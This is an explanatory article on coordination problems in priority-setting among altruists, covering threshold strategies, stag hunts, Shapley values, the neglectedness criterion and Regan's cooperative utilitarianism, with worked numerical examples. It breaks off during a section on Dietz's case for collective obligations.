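# Coordination problems in priority-setting: strategies that depend on others, and how default priorities form

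## What it means for a priority to depend on other people's choices

Priority-setting means deciding which problems, or which approaches to a problem, get limited money, time and people. A government does this through a budget. In many communities, such as the scientists in a field, the campaigners in a movement or the donors to a cause, nobody is in charge. Each member chooses separately, and the community's priorities are the combined result of those choices.

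A person can judge some choices without considering what other people will do. A donor who buys a mosquito net protects whoever sleeps under it, whether or not anyone else buys nets. But the value of a boycott depends on how many people join. One household that boycotts a manufacturer goes without a product and changes nothing, while a boycott by half the manufacturer's customers may change a lot. The number or share of people who pursue a strategy is its uptake, and a strategy that yields little or nothing until enough people pursue it is a threshold strategy. A community can stay with something worse than an available threshold strategy even though every member chooses sensibly. A popular option can also draw in so many people that the latest to join add almost nothing, while other options have too few.

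### Who decides, and what they compare

Many of the examples come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. William MacAskill, one of its founders, described how it makes decisions in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023). The movement has no chief executive, and no organisation regards itself as responsible for the whole. Donors choose grants, researchers choose questions and people choose careers, often with advice from non-profits such as 80,000 Hours. But influence is uneven. When MacAskill wrote, one funder, Open Philanthropy, supplied around 70% of the money for building up the movement, and a movement-building project with a budget of a million dollars a year probably needed its support.

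That funder is now called Coefficient Giving and has directed over $8 billion in grants since 2014. It compares causes on importance (how large and severe the problem is), neglectedness (whether it already gets adequate attention and resources) and tractability (how likely more resources are to bring progress). Neglectedness makes the comparison depend on other people's choices, usually by counting against causes that many others already support. This can be a mistake for a threshold strategy, since the presence of others may be what makes joining worthwhile.

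Coefficient Giving observes that most giving goes to areas that donors choose out of personal passion or experience. In a market, a rising price gives producers a reason to make more of something, but MacAskill points out that charities have no such signal to show which services people need most. People therefore rely on one another's judgment. MacAskill adds that people in effective altruism fairly commonly work on an area because they think better-informed people consider it important, without wholly understanding the reasons. A community that chooses this way may develop a default priority, which members work on or fund unless they have a particular reason not to.

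### Marginal value and single-player reasoning

The marginal value of a contribution is the extra good it does, given what everyone else contributes. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, gives a simple case. A charity can use $5,000, and any money beyond that is wasted. Two donors are each thinking of giving $5,000. The first donor's gift does all the good the charity can do with the money if the second donor doesn't give, and no good if the second donor does. The charity's work is equally good in both cases, so a donor who knows everything about the charity but nothing about the other donor cannot say what the gift is worth.

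One approach, called single-player reasoning, is to treat everyone else's actions as fixed and choose the best remaining action. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* (2018) acknowledges that this often works. For example, if the other donors in an area give out of emotional attachment, they will not change their plans in response to a newcomer. The newcomer can therefore predict where their money will go and fund the best option they have missed.

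Single-player reasoning, which treats other people's choices as fixed, goes wrong when those people respond. Suppose a research institute is $100,000 short. A donor reasoning this way would credit a gift of that size with $100,000 worth of research. But if the donor holds back, others will probably fill the gap eventually, so the gift achieves less than it seems to. It still has value, because it frees those other donors to fund something else and spares the institute's leaders some fundraising. Most of its value then comes from what the freed money funds. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) gives the example of a donor who wants to give only where nobody else will. If many donors adopt that policy, each waits for the rest, and charities spend months raising money that everyone agrees they should have.

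Threshold strategies cause a different difficulty. 80,000 Hours describes how a single-player reasoner would assess a large social change: estimate its value, V, and the increase in its probability that comes from one's own work, p, and pursue it if V × p exceeds the value of the next best option. The formula is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in estimating p. If a campaign needs a hundred people, p is close to zero for someone who expects to be the only recruit, but it may be close to one for someone who expects to be the hundredth, whose contribution is pivotal because it brings the campaign to its threshold. Recruits can't determine which position they are in by studying the campaign's merits.

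When everyone reasons in this way and nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone, the group has reached a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium can still be bad, and two small games show different ways this can happen.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells and invite each to inform on the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and informing counts as defecting. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). The first number in each entry is the payoff to "you" and the second is the other person's.

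| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other person cooperates, defecting gets you 4 instead of 3. If the other person defects, defecting gets you 2 instead of 1. Defecting is better either way, so both people defect and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Being confident that the other person will cooperate doesn't help, because you still gain by defecting.

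The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a hunter leaves the group's deer hunt to chase a passing hare. In the game, catching the stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each hunter wants to do what the other does. Hunting hare is always worth 3, while hunting stag is worth 4 if the other hunter also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. So there are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. A careful hunter's choice depends on p, the probability they assign to their partner hunting stag. Hunting stag is worth 4p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally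 likely to hunt either animal expects only 2 from hunting stag, so choosing hare is neither selfish nor a mistake.

A coordination problem, in the strict sense, has several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. 80,000 Hours uses "coordination failure" more loosely and makes the prisoner's dilemma its chief example. This looser usage hides a practical difference. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need a change in their payoffs, such as a penalty for defecting, while players in a stag hunt, which is a coordination problem in the strict sense, need only assurance, meaning good reason to expect that enough others will do their part.

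In some situations neither problem arises. In a game that Skyrms (2009) calls "Prisoner's Delight", a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, while a player whose partner defects gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is best whatever the partner does, so a player can choose correctly without predicting the partner's choice. Buying mosquito nets is roughly like this, at least until there are enough nets.

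### Why a shared aim does not remove the problem

People who share a single goal avoid one obstacle to cooperation, the prisoner's dilemma. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, imagines two players who each want only to maximise the total money the pair collects. A prisoner's dilemma requires the players to rank the outcomes differently, because the outcome in which one cooperates and the other defects is the worst for the first and the best for the second. Players with a single common goal can never face this dilemma because they rank every outcome the same way.

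The tables show this. If both people in the prisoner's dilemma care only about the total payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, one cooperator and one defector 5, and mutual defection 4. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does, which turns the dilemma into a Prisoner's Delight. If both people in the stag hunt care only about the total, two stag hunters are worth 8, two hare hunters 6, and one of each 3. Someone whose partner hunts hare should still hunt hare, since 6 beats 3, so both equilibria remain. The shared aim does make the better equilibrium easier to reach, because hunting stag is now the better choice when the partner is more than three eighths likely to do the same, rather than three quarters. But two people who expect each other to hunt hare will still hunt hare, even though both care only about the total.

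Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, also show, more generally, that altruism cannot eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games, but that a concern for what would happen if others acted as one does oneself can. Altruism can even create coordination problems that selfish people would not have, as in the model presented in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006). Tilley gives a small example. Two players each receive $9 if they make the same choice. If their choices differ, the one who picked the first option gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both pick the first option, which pays better whatever the other does. Players who give the same weight to each other's gains as to their own care only about matching, and they have no way to tell which option to match on.

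Real communities share their aims only in part, and even a small difference in aims can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. When Tilley has each player put a weight of 0.55 on the other's gain and 0.45 on their own, they face the dilemma again, this time because each is too eager to give way. Disagreement about what is good can also divide people. In the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a centre founded at Oxford to study how to do the most good with limited resources, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues describe two donors who agree on the best use of money but disagree on the second best. Suppose each values the agreed project at 10, their own second choice at 6 and the other donor's at 2, and one gift is enough for any project. If both fund their own second choices, each counts 8 units of good done. If only one funds the agreed project, that donor counts 12 and the other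 counts 16. Each would therefore fund the agreed project if the other did not, but would much prefer that the other fund it.

So the stag hunt is an approximation for such communities, though often a better one than the prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings strengthen the case for it. Skyrms supposes that two people in the prisoner's dilemma above always have a 60% chance of playing another round, and that each either always defects or cooperates conditionally, stopping for good once the other defects. Against a conditional cooperator, conditional cooperation earns 7.5 over the whole series and constant defection earns 7. Against a constant defector, they earn 4 and 5 respectively. Each person therefore does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. With the prospect of meeting again, trust that the other will cooperate is enough to make cooperation the better choice, though cooperation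 is still not guaranteed.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours doubted that any of this was pressing. It argued that hunters who can talk will both go for the stag, since neither gains by breaking the agreement, so a stag hunt should cause trouble only where people don't know there is a stag. This argument is persuasive for two people but weakens as numbers grow. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never could. If a hunt needs everyone, and ten other people decide independently, each must be a little over 97% likely to turn up before a self-interested hunter should join them. In 2018, 80,000 Hours was less optimistic. It observed that some improvements require everyone to switch at once, and that this takes common knowledge, meaning that each person has to know that everyone else is going to switch.

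### Too few people and too many

A community can misplace its effort in two ways. The marginal value of joining a threshold strategy rises as uptake approaches the threshold, so too few people may join because each sees little value in being early. The opposite risk, that too many people join, arises when an option is popular and its best opportunities are already taken, because marginal value then falls as uptake grows. The charity that can use only $5,000 is an example of this second case. The two donors want to do different things, but if both act on the same evidence without consulting each other, they will do the same thing. The loss is mainly what the money would have done elsewhere, rather than the wasted gift itself, and this is what the term "crowding out" refers to.

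A community can have too many people working on some options and too few on others that need a threshold number to succeed, and the remedies for these problems conflict. Advice to look for what others neglect reduces crowding, but it also keeps people from gathering in the numbers a threshold strategy needs. Advice to join what others are doing helps reach those numbers but makes crowding worse. Following either is risky without some idea of how an option's value changes as more people choose it. It may therefore be better to study the portfolio, meaning how the whole community's effort is divided among options. 80,000 Hours partly takes this approach in its practical advice, which includes that each person should try to move that division towards the best one.

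### Where the question came from

Moral philosophers took up this subject in the 1960s, when they argued over whether people who each do the most good they individually can will also do the most good they could together. Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan gave cases in which they may not. More or less separately, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a scientific community should divide its members between rival approaches when each scientist has reason to choose the more promising one.

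Effective altruists took up this question in the mid-2010s for a practical reason. In 2016, 80,000 Hours wrote that single-player reasoning had worked well when the movement was small but was breaking down in a community of thousands whose members changed their plans in response to one another. The EA Forum's *Altruistic coordination* lists discussions from 2016 onwards and defines the topic as how individual altruists should act when the impact of each person's decisions depends on what the others do.

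Greaves and colleagues list research questions for economists and philosophers about how altruists' priorities depend on one another's choices. They suggest that altruists with similar moral and factual beliefs may face something like a stag hunt, in which they gain more by coordinating, and ask how to apply game theory to their decisions. They also ask what comparative advantage implies for a community whose members differ in skills, information and values, and whether mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape behaviour, could help altruists fund shared projects or report honestly what they know. People with different moral views might also gain by trading support for each other's causes. Finally, they list possible reasons for spreading money across causes, including diminishing returns and the value of learning from several attempts, and ask which apply to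 an individual donor, which to a large foundation, and which only to the worldwide community of altruists as a whole.

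## How enough uptake makes a strategy worthwhile

Suppose each of ten researchers cares only about how much good the group produces. A researcher who works alone produces 1 unit. The researchers could instead attempt a joint project, which produces 30 units if at least six join and nothing if fewer do. Nobody can do both, so each person who joins gives up 1 unit of solo work.

| Number who join | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
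|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Output of those working alone | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 34 | 33 | 30 |

If all ten work alone, they produce 10 units. If one of them switched to the project, the total would fall to 9, so nobody has a reason to switch, and working alone is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for six to join the project while four work alone, which produces 34 units. If one of the six left, the project would fail and the total would fall to 5. If one of the other four joined, the project would gain nothing and the total would fall to 33.

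The total is highest when exactly six people join. When all ten join, they produce 30 units, three times what they produce alone, but four of them add nothing, and any one person could leave and raise the total to 31. There are 210 equally good ways to choose six people from ten, so researchers who agree that six should join still have to settle which six. The total is lowest with five joiners, because each person who joins reduces it until the sixth makes the project succeed.

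### When joining pays

A researcher who has to decide without knowing what the other nine will do can be in one of three positions. If four or fewer of the others join, the project fails whatever this researcher does. If exactly five join, this researcher's choice determines whether the project succeeds, and is worth the full 30 units. If six or more join, the project succeeds anyway. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) labels these positions "lost cause", "pivotal" and "redundant", respectively.

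The joiner gives up 1 unit in every case, so joining changes the expected total by 30 times the chance of being pivotal, minus 1. Joining is therefore worthwhile when that chance is above one in thirty, or about 3.3%. In general, the chance of being pivotal times the project's value must exceed what the joiner gives up.

To put a number on the chance, suppose each of the other nine joins with probability p, independently of the rest. Any particular five join while the remaining four stay out with probability p⁵(1 − p)⁴. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, written C(9,5), so the chance of being pivotal is

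C(9,5) × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁴ = 126 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁴.

| Probability that each of the others joins | Chance that exactly five do | Expected addition to the project, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.4% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.2 |

The last column exceeds the 1 unit given up only when p is between about 0.24 and 0.84. Below that range the project will probably fail even if the researcher joins, and above it the project will probably succeed without them. At p = 0.24, joining roughly breaks even, even though the researcher expects only about two of the other nine to join, because the project is worth 30 times what the researcher gives up. If the project were worth 10 units instead of 30, joining would be worthwhile only when p is between about 0.33 and 0.77.

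Game theorists have studied this problem since Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal modelled it in 1984. In their version, each person who joins bears a private cost and everyone benefits from the result, but the condition for joining has the same form. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that as p, the probability that each person joins, increases, the chance of being pivotal rises to a single peak and then falls. With a threshold of k people in a group of n, the peak is at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is five ninths for the ten researchers. When the cost is low enough, there are three equilibria in which everyone joins with the same probability, at p = 0, 0.24 and 0.84 in the example.

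The middle one, p = 0.24, is unstable. If each researcher thinks the others are slightly more than 24% likely to join, joining is worthwhile, so more of them join and expectations rise until p reaches 0.84, where joining stops being worthwhile. If expectations start slightly below 24%, participation falls to zero. The tipping point is therefore an expected participation rate of 24%, much lower than the 60% of the group that the project needs. At p = 0.84, the project succeeds almost 99% of the time and the expected total is about 31 units. This falls short of 34 mostly because too many researchers join, since nobody has arranged who should stay out.

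A larger pool of potential recruits makes this worse. Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the group grows while the threshold stays the same, the project becomes less likely to succeed, even in the best of these equilibria, because each person is more willing to leave the work to others.

### When nobody knows how many will join

A researcher who has no idea what p is could treat every number of other joiners, from zero to nine, as equally likely. The chance that exactly five others join is one in ten, so joining adds an expected 3 units to the project, for a net gain of 2. Those 3 units also equal each researcher's share if the project's output is divided equally among all ten.

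The two numbers agree for a general reason. Write v(k) for the project's value with k joiners. A researcher who joins m others adds v(m + 1) − v(m). Averaged over the ten equally likely values of m, this comes to

[v(1) − v(0) + v(2) − v(1) + … + v(10) − v(9)] ÷ 10.

Every term cancels except v(10) and v(0), leaving 30 ÷ 10 = 3. The answer would be the same if the threshold were two people or nine, or if the value rose in several steps. It is also the same if the researcher treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

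Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan each use this kind of averaging. They argue that someone who gives up chicken has a small chance of triggering a correspondingly large cut in production, so the expected effect is about the same as if each purchase caused one chicken to be raised. Hilary Greaves makes the same calculation in reply to critics who think that focusing on individual choices must hide the value of collective action.

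The average can still mislead, because it divides the project among all ten people when only six are needed. Suppose the project were worth 8 units. Six joiners and four solo workers would produce 12, more than the 10 that all ten would produce working alone. But a researcher who thinks every number of joiners equally likely would expect to add only 0.8 by joining, less than the 1 unit from working alone, and would stay out. The same is true of any project worth between 6 and 10 units.

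### Judging the next dollar by the last one

The researchers in the example at least know what the project would achieve and how many people it needs. A donor comparing charities usually has only a record of what past spending achieved. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe how charity evaluators, particularly those concerned with global poverty, use such records. An evaluator divides a programme's total benefit by its total cost or, with better data, the latest increase in benefit by the latest increase in cost. The evaluator then predicts that each further dollar will do about as much good as the last, until the charity has all the money it can use. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism".

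The method works when benefits grow smoothly with spending, as they roughly do with mosquito nets. It fails when returns are lumpy, meaning they arrive in large jumps. If three researchers have joined the project, the third added nothing, so the method predicts that the fourth will add nothing too. It correctly predicts the same for the fifth, but it is wrong about the sixth, who adds 30 units. Once six have joined, it predicts another 30 units from the seventh, who will add none. Using the project's average return instead gives a prediction of 5 units, which is still too high.

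Côté and Steuwer illustrate the first mistake with a farmer, Mnemosyne, who has to clear a heavy lump of hardened magma from her field. She can't move it alone, so she calls her wife, Scathach, and they move it together. If we count the workers in order of arrival, Mnemosyne's marginal product is zero and Scathach's is one lump, although neither worked better than the other. If Mnemosyne has more lumps to clear and judges future workers by the first one's output, she will never hire anyone. She needs to ask what two workers could do together and what it would cost to hire them both.

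Côté and Steuwer say that, in principle, the Shapley value solves this problem. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time in random order, and credit each with what their arrival adds. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Each farmer arrives second in half the orders, so each is worth half a lump. For a group of n people, Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, gives the formula

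φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here S is a set of people who might arrive before person i, |S| is the number of people in it, and the first bracket is the probability that exactly those people arrive before i. For the ten researchers, only sets of five matter. There are 126 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 1,260, so a researcher has a one-in-ten chance of arriving sixth and a Shapley value of 3 units.

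This is the same averaging calculation as before, because a random order of arrival makes every number of predecessors equally likely, as the uninformed researcher assumed for the number of joiners. But a Shapley value divides credit on the assumption that everyone takes part, and it doesn't predict whether they will. It stays at 3 even if each of the others is only 10% likely to join. In that case the expected gain from joining is about 0.02, and joining because of the Shapley value alone would be a bad bet.

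### When the tipping point is unknown

Côté and Steuwer are most concerned with campaigns against harmful customs, such as female genital mutilation. Where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, and women have few prospects outside marriage, a family that abandons the practice alone makes its daughter worse off. If enough families abandon it, the penalty disappears and the rest have good reason to follow, as happened with footbinding in China. In Côté and Steuwer's simplified game, two women each get 4 if neither conforms and −1 if both do, while a woman who refuses alone gets −3.

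A campaign that persuades families one at a time therefore does harm, at least to their immediate welfare, until it reaches the tipping point, when it does enormous good all at once. Nobody knows in advance where that point is, because past cases are few, attitudes differ from place to place, and it is unclear which earlier successes are similar enough to learn from. Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors usually cannot calculate a Shapley value for such a campaign.

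They contrast a campaign against a custom with a water treatment plant, which is useless until someone has paid the fixed costs of building it. After that, each extra day of operation provides about the same amount of sanitation. Engineers can estimate the fixed costs fairly well, so an evaluator can add them to the ordinary calculation. The campaign has no comparable point after which its returns become smooth and predictable.

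Calculating the Shapley value takes less information than Côté and Steuwer suggest, at least when the participants are interchangeable. In that case it depends only on the value of the project when everyone joins and the number of people sharing it, so each of the ten researchers has a value of 3 whether the threshold is two people or nine. However, a donor doesn't know whether the whole pool of potential supporters would be enough, or how many of them will take part. This is as much an obstacle to calculating the expected value as it is to calculating the Shapley value.

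### What neglectedness assumes

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns importance, tractability and neglectedness into a calculation, and calls the first two scale and solvability. The good done by an extra dollar is the product of three terms:

- scale, the good done by solving a given share of the problem;
- solvability, the share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources;
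- neglectedness, the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

A $100,000 gift increases the resources of a $1 million field by 10% and those of a $100 million field by 0.1%, so the third term is a hundred times larger for the smaller field. 80,000 Hours puts the terms on logarithmic scales, so they can be added instead of multiplied, and two extra points represent a tenfold increase.

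This arithmetic holds whatever the returns are, because the intermediate quantities cancel. But treating solvability as a fixed feature of a problem, and then preferring the problem with fewer resources, requires an assumption about returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* explains that if solvability is fixed, each doubling of resources solves about the same fraction of the problem. Returns are then logarithmic, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

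In the joint project, by contrast, going from one researcher to two solves nothing, nor does going from two to four, but going from four to eight completes the project. Solvability therefore depends on how many people have already joined. The neglectedness score makes matters worse, since it is highest for the first recruits, who achieve nothing alone, and has fallen considerably by the time a sixth recruit could bring in all 30 units. After the sixth, the criterion correctly counts against more people joining.

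In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi traces the assumption of diminishing returns through several of effective altruism's introductory texts. In a talk Broi quotes, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compares doing good to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground and later arrivals have to dig. His real-world example is mass vaccination, which was extremely cost-effective until the Gates Foundation funded much of it, leaving later donors with less cost-effective work.

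Broi's reply is that a large seam of gold may lie deep underground, where only many people working together can reach it. He gives a game for two altruists, in which the numbers are the total good they do:

| | Other funds the joint effort | Other takes the easy option |
|---|---|---|
| **You fund the joint effort** | 2 | 0.6 |
| **You take the easy option** | 0.6 | 1 |

The easy option has diminishing returns, since one person gets 0.6 from it and two people get only 1 between them. The joint effort needs both people, so someone who assesses it by what a single contribution achieves will value it at zero and may never propose it. Broi also observes that a community which always takes the easiest opportunity first has no reason to save its money until it can afford something larger. Early successes may even make the larger change harder to achieve. For instance, if a charity provides a service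 the state ought to provide, the people best able to press the government for it may use the charity and stop campaigning.

Broi admits that uncontroversial examples of increasing returns are hard to find. A law either passes or fails, so some amount of lobbying must make the difference, but if nobody knows that amount, the expected return on lobbying may still diminish from the start. 80,000 Hours thinks that diminishing returns are the norm and that increasing returns probably occur only on a small scale within a problem area, if at all. This is plausible for broad areas such as global health. An area containing a hundred separate joint projects, each with its own threshold, would have fairly smooth, diminishing returns overall if people completed the most productive projects first. 80,000 Hours could be right about such an area and still misjudge any single project within it.

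Feng, writing on the EA Forum, argues that increasing returns are more common than this. High initial costs, learning from experience and technologies that become more useful as others adopt them can all produce an S-shaped curve, on which returns rise before they fall. Feng's main example is solar power, which attracted most of the record $386 billion invested in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Each new installation helps lower costs and encourages investment in storage and grids. The example shows that a crowded field can still have room to grow, but not that a donor's extra dollar does more there than elsewhere, since governments and companies may well fund solar power through its period of rising returns without philanthropy.

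### When expected value answers the objection

Not knowing the threshold can make joining easier to justify. Suppose the ten researchers think the project is equally likely to need any number of people from one to ten. Each recruit then adds 10 percentage points to the probability of success, or 3 expected units, and gives up 1. The first person to join adds as much expected value as the last, so working alone is no longer an equilibrium and all ten will join. Their expected total of 30 is lower than the 34 they could reach if they knew they needed six, but they can no longer get stuck working alone for a total of 10.

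If the project is worth 8 units, however, not knowing the threshold keeps everyone from joining, because each recruit adds only 0.8. Six people who knew the threshold could have produced a total of 12. McBride derived the general result that wider uncertainty about the threshold should raise contributions when the project is valuable enough and lower them when it is not.

McBride tested the prediction on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of five. Each student could keep or spend a token, and the whole group received a reward if the number who spent reached a threshold. He varied the reward and how precisely the students knew the threshold. The results matched his prediction only in part, and the students did not consistently maximise their expected earnings. But they were more likely to spend a token when their own estimates of what the others would do implied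 a better chance that it would decide whether the group reached the threshold. People seem to respond to that chance, even if they don't calculate it accurately.

So Côté and Steuwer's objection has a good answer when the uncertainty is wide enough to include low thresholds, but often it isn't. If the researchers know that the project is equally likely to need five, six or seven people, the first four recruits again add nothing, and working alone is again an equilibrium.

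Knowing how many others will take part can have the same effect. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that sales will stay well below 18,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. A naive average would put it at one extra shirt, because it gives each purchase a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes a similar point about a voter in a safe state, where polls give one candidate at least 56% of the vote.

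This kind of knowledge matters more in large groups. A version of the example a hundred times larger has a thousand researchers, a threshold of 600 and a project worth 3,000 units. If each of the others is known to join independently with probability 0.5, one more recruit adds less than a millionth of a unit, compared with 7.4 in the group of ten. The range of p in which joining pays shrinks from 0.24–0.84 to about 0.55–0.64. But if every number of joiners is equally likely, a recruit adds 3 units, the same as in the group of ten.

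Between these extremes, the result depends on how likely participation is to come close to the threshold. If the researcher thinks the crucial number is half as likely as on an even spread, joining adds 1.5 units instead of 3. Since joining means giving up 1 unit, it is worthwhile as long as that number is at least a third as likely as on an even spread. Someone with only a vague idea of the numbers may meet this modest requirement. It fails when there is good evidence that participation will fall far short of the threshold or that the project already has plenty of support.

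The value of a small contribution is easier to estimate when thresholds repeat than when there is only one. According to a comment on *Collective Action and Individual Impact*, a $10 gift is very unlikely to decide whether a distribution of mosquito nets goes ahead, since one may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But if the charity organises another distribution each time it has raised enough, and the donor has no idea how close it is to the next one, the gift's small chance of triggering a whole distribution is worth about $10 of nets in expectation. A campaign to end a custom, by contrast, may have only one tipping point, and its supporters often have some idea of how far away it is.

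Even where an estimate is possible, a donor may distrust it and prefer charities with a measured record. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has said that it generally favours strong evidence of a large benefit over weak evidence of a far larger one. Côté and Steuwer think this caution is reasonable but not obligatory. If every donor is this cautious, they argue, the money will always go to health and income, which are easy to measure, and goods such as liberty will be underfunded. They conclude that supporting either kind of charity is permissible. They also concede that rough estimates may reliably favour some campaigns over others, which leaves more room for expected-value reasoning than their main argument implies.

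A low estimate of one's own effect can be correct for two different reasons. First, perhaps only four of the ten researchers would ever consider the project. Joining is then pointless both for each of them and for all four together, so they lose nothing by reasoning individually. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best-known arguments against individual action are often of this kind, because they count equally against action by the whole group of people likely to cooperate. Second, perhaps all ten would gladly join, but each stays out only because they expect the others to stay out. Each is then right that joining would achieve almost nothing, and together they give up 24 units.

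In this second situation, changing what the others expect is more important than deciding whether to join. If everyone's probability of joining is 0.1, the expected total is about 9 units. If a meeting could raise it to 0.6, the expected total would be about 23. Broi points out that an altruist can also estimate the expected value of contacting other people. One researcher could give up a unit of solo work to organise that meeting, and the group's expected gain would still be about 13 units.

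## Whether individuals should act on what the group could achieve

When all ten researchers work alone, each does the best they can given what the others do, and together they produce 10 units instead of 34. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in such cases. Allan Gibbard raised the problem in 1965 as a difficulty for act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other available act would have better consequences. Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) is entirely about this problem.

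Regan imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. Both want the resulting world to be as good as possible, and the numbers below give its value.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has acted rightly by the act-utilitarian standard, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0, yet they have reached only the second-best outcome. They would also have acted rightly if both had pushed. The theory allows either result and gives them no reason to prefer the better one.

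The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued roughly that two sensible people would obviously both push, because rational, well-meaning and well-informed people will choose the actions that together do the most good. Regan agrees that it is obvious what they should do, but says this is obvious from common sense, not from act-utilitarianism. If Poof for some reason doesn't push, then under act-utilitarianism Whiff shouldn't push either.

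Giving each participant an equal share of the credit does not help. Regan supposes that a project needs 60 of 100 people, each of whom could produce 1 unit alone. If the project is worth 110 units and 99 people have joined, the last person would get credit for 1.1 units by joining, so under this rule they should join, although the project doesn't need them. If it is worth 50 units and 59 people have joined, the next person would get credit for only 0.83 units, so under this rule they should stay out, although their joining would produce all 50 units.

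### Cooperative utilitarianism

Regan wanted a theory that works however many people follow it. Act-utilitarianism works for one person, who always does the most good possible in the circumstances, but it doesn't guarantee the best result when everyone follows it. A rule of doing one's part in whatever would be best if everyone took part has the opposite fault. It would send a single researcher to the joint project while the other nine worked alone, which lowers the total from 10 to 9. Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, asks each person to:

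1. be ready to take part in a joint attempt to produce the best outcome;
2. find out who else is ready and understands the situation;
3. work out what everyone else will do;
4. identify the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do;
5. carry out their own part of that plan.

If seven of the ten researchers are willing to cooperate and three insist on working alone, the best plan is for six of the seven to join the project and the seventh to work alone, for a total of 34. If only four are willing, they should all work alone. Someone who finds no willing partners should do whatever act-utilitarianism recommends.

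The second step is the hardest, because cooperation depends on what each person believes about the other, including the other's beliefs. Suppose Poof is willing to cooperate but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish and won't push. Poof will then hold back, and if Whiff realises this, Whiff can do no better than to hold back too. Regan thinks a few correct beliefs of this kind are enough, as long as nobody has false ones about the rest. He mainly wants to show that such a theory is possible, and people still have to find out in practice who is willing to cooperate.

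### Dietz's case for collective obligations

Critics of effective altruism have raised the same problem. In a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan called the movement "profoundly individualistic" and objected that it took the individual, rather than the community, class or state, as the subject of moral theory. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, suggested that people persuaded by Peter Singer's arguments for giving would do far more good if they all put their money and time into radical political reform instead of charity. He added that calculating each person's marginal contribution guarantees that the existing system will survive.

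Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, uses Gibbard's and Regan's problem to make this criticism more precise. In the example, two donors can each give to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to very poor people, or to a group campaigning to remove restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors fund the campaign, it succeeds and lifts millions out of poverty, but one gift alone achieves nothing. If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good they can given the other's choice, even though together they could have lifted millions out of poverty.

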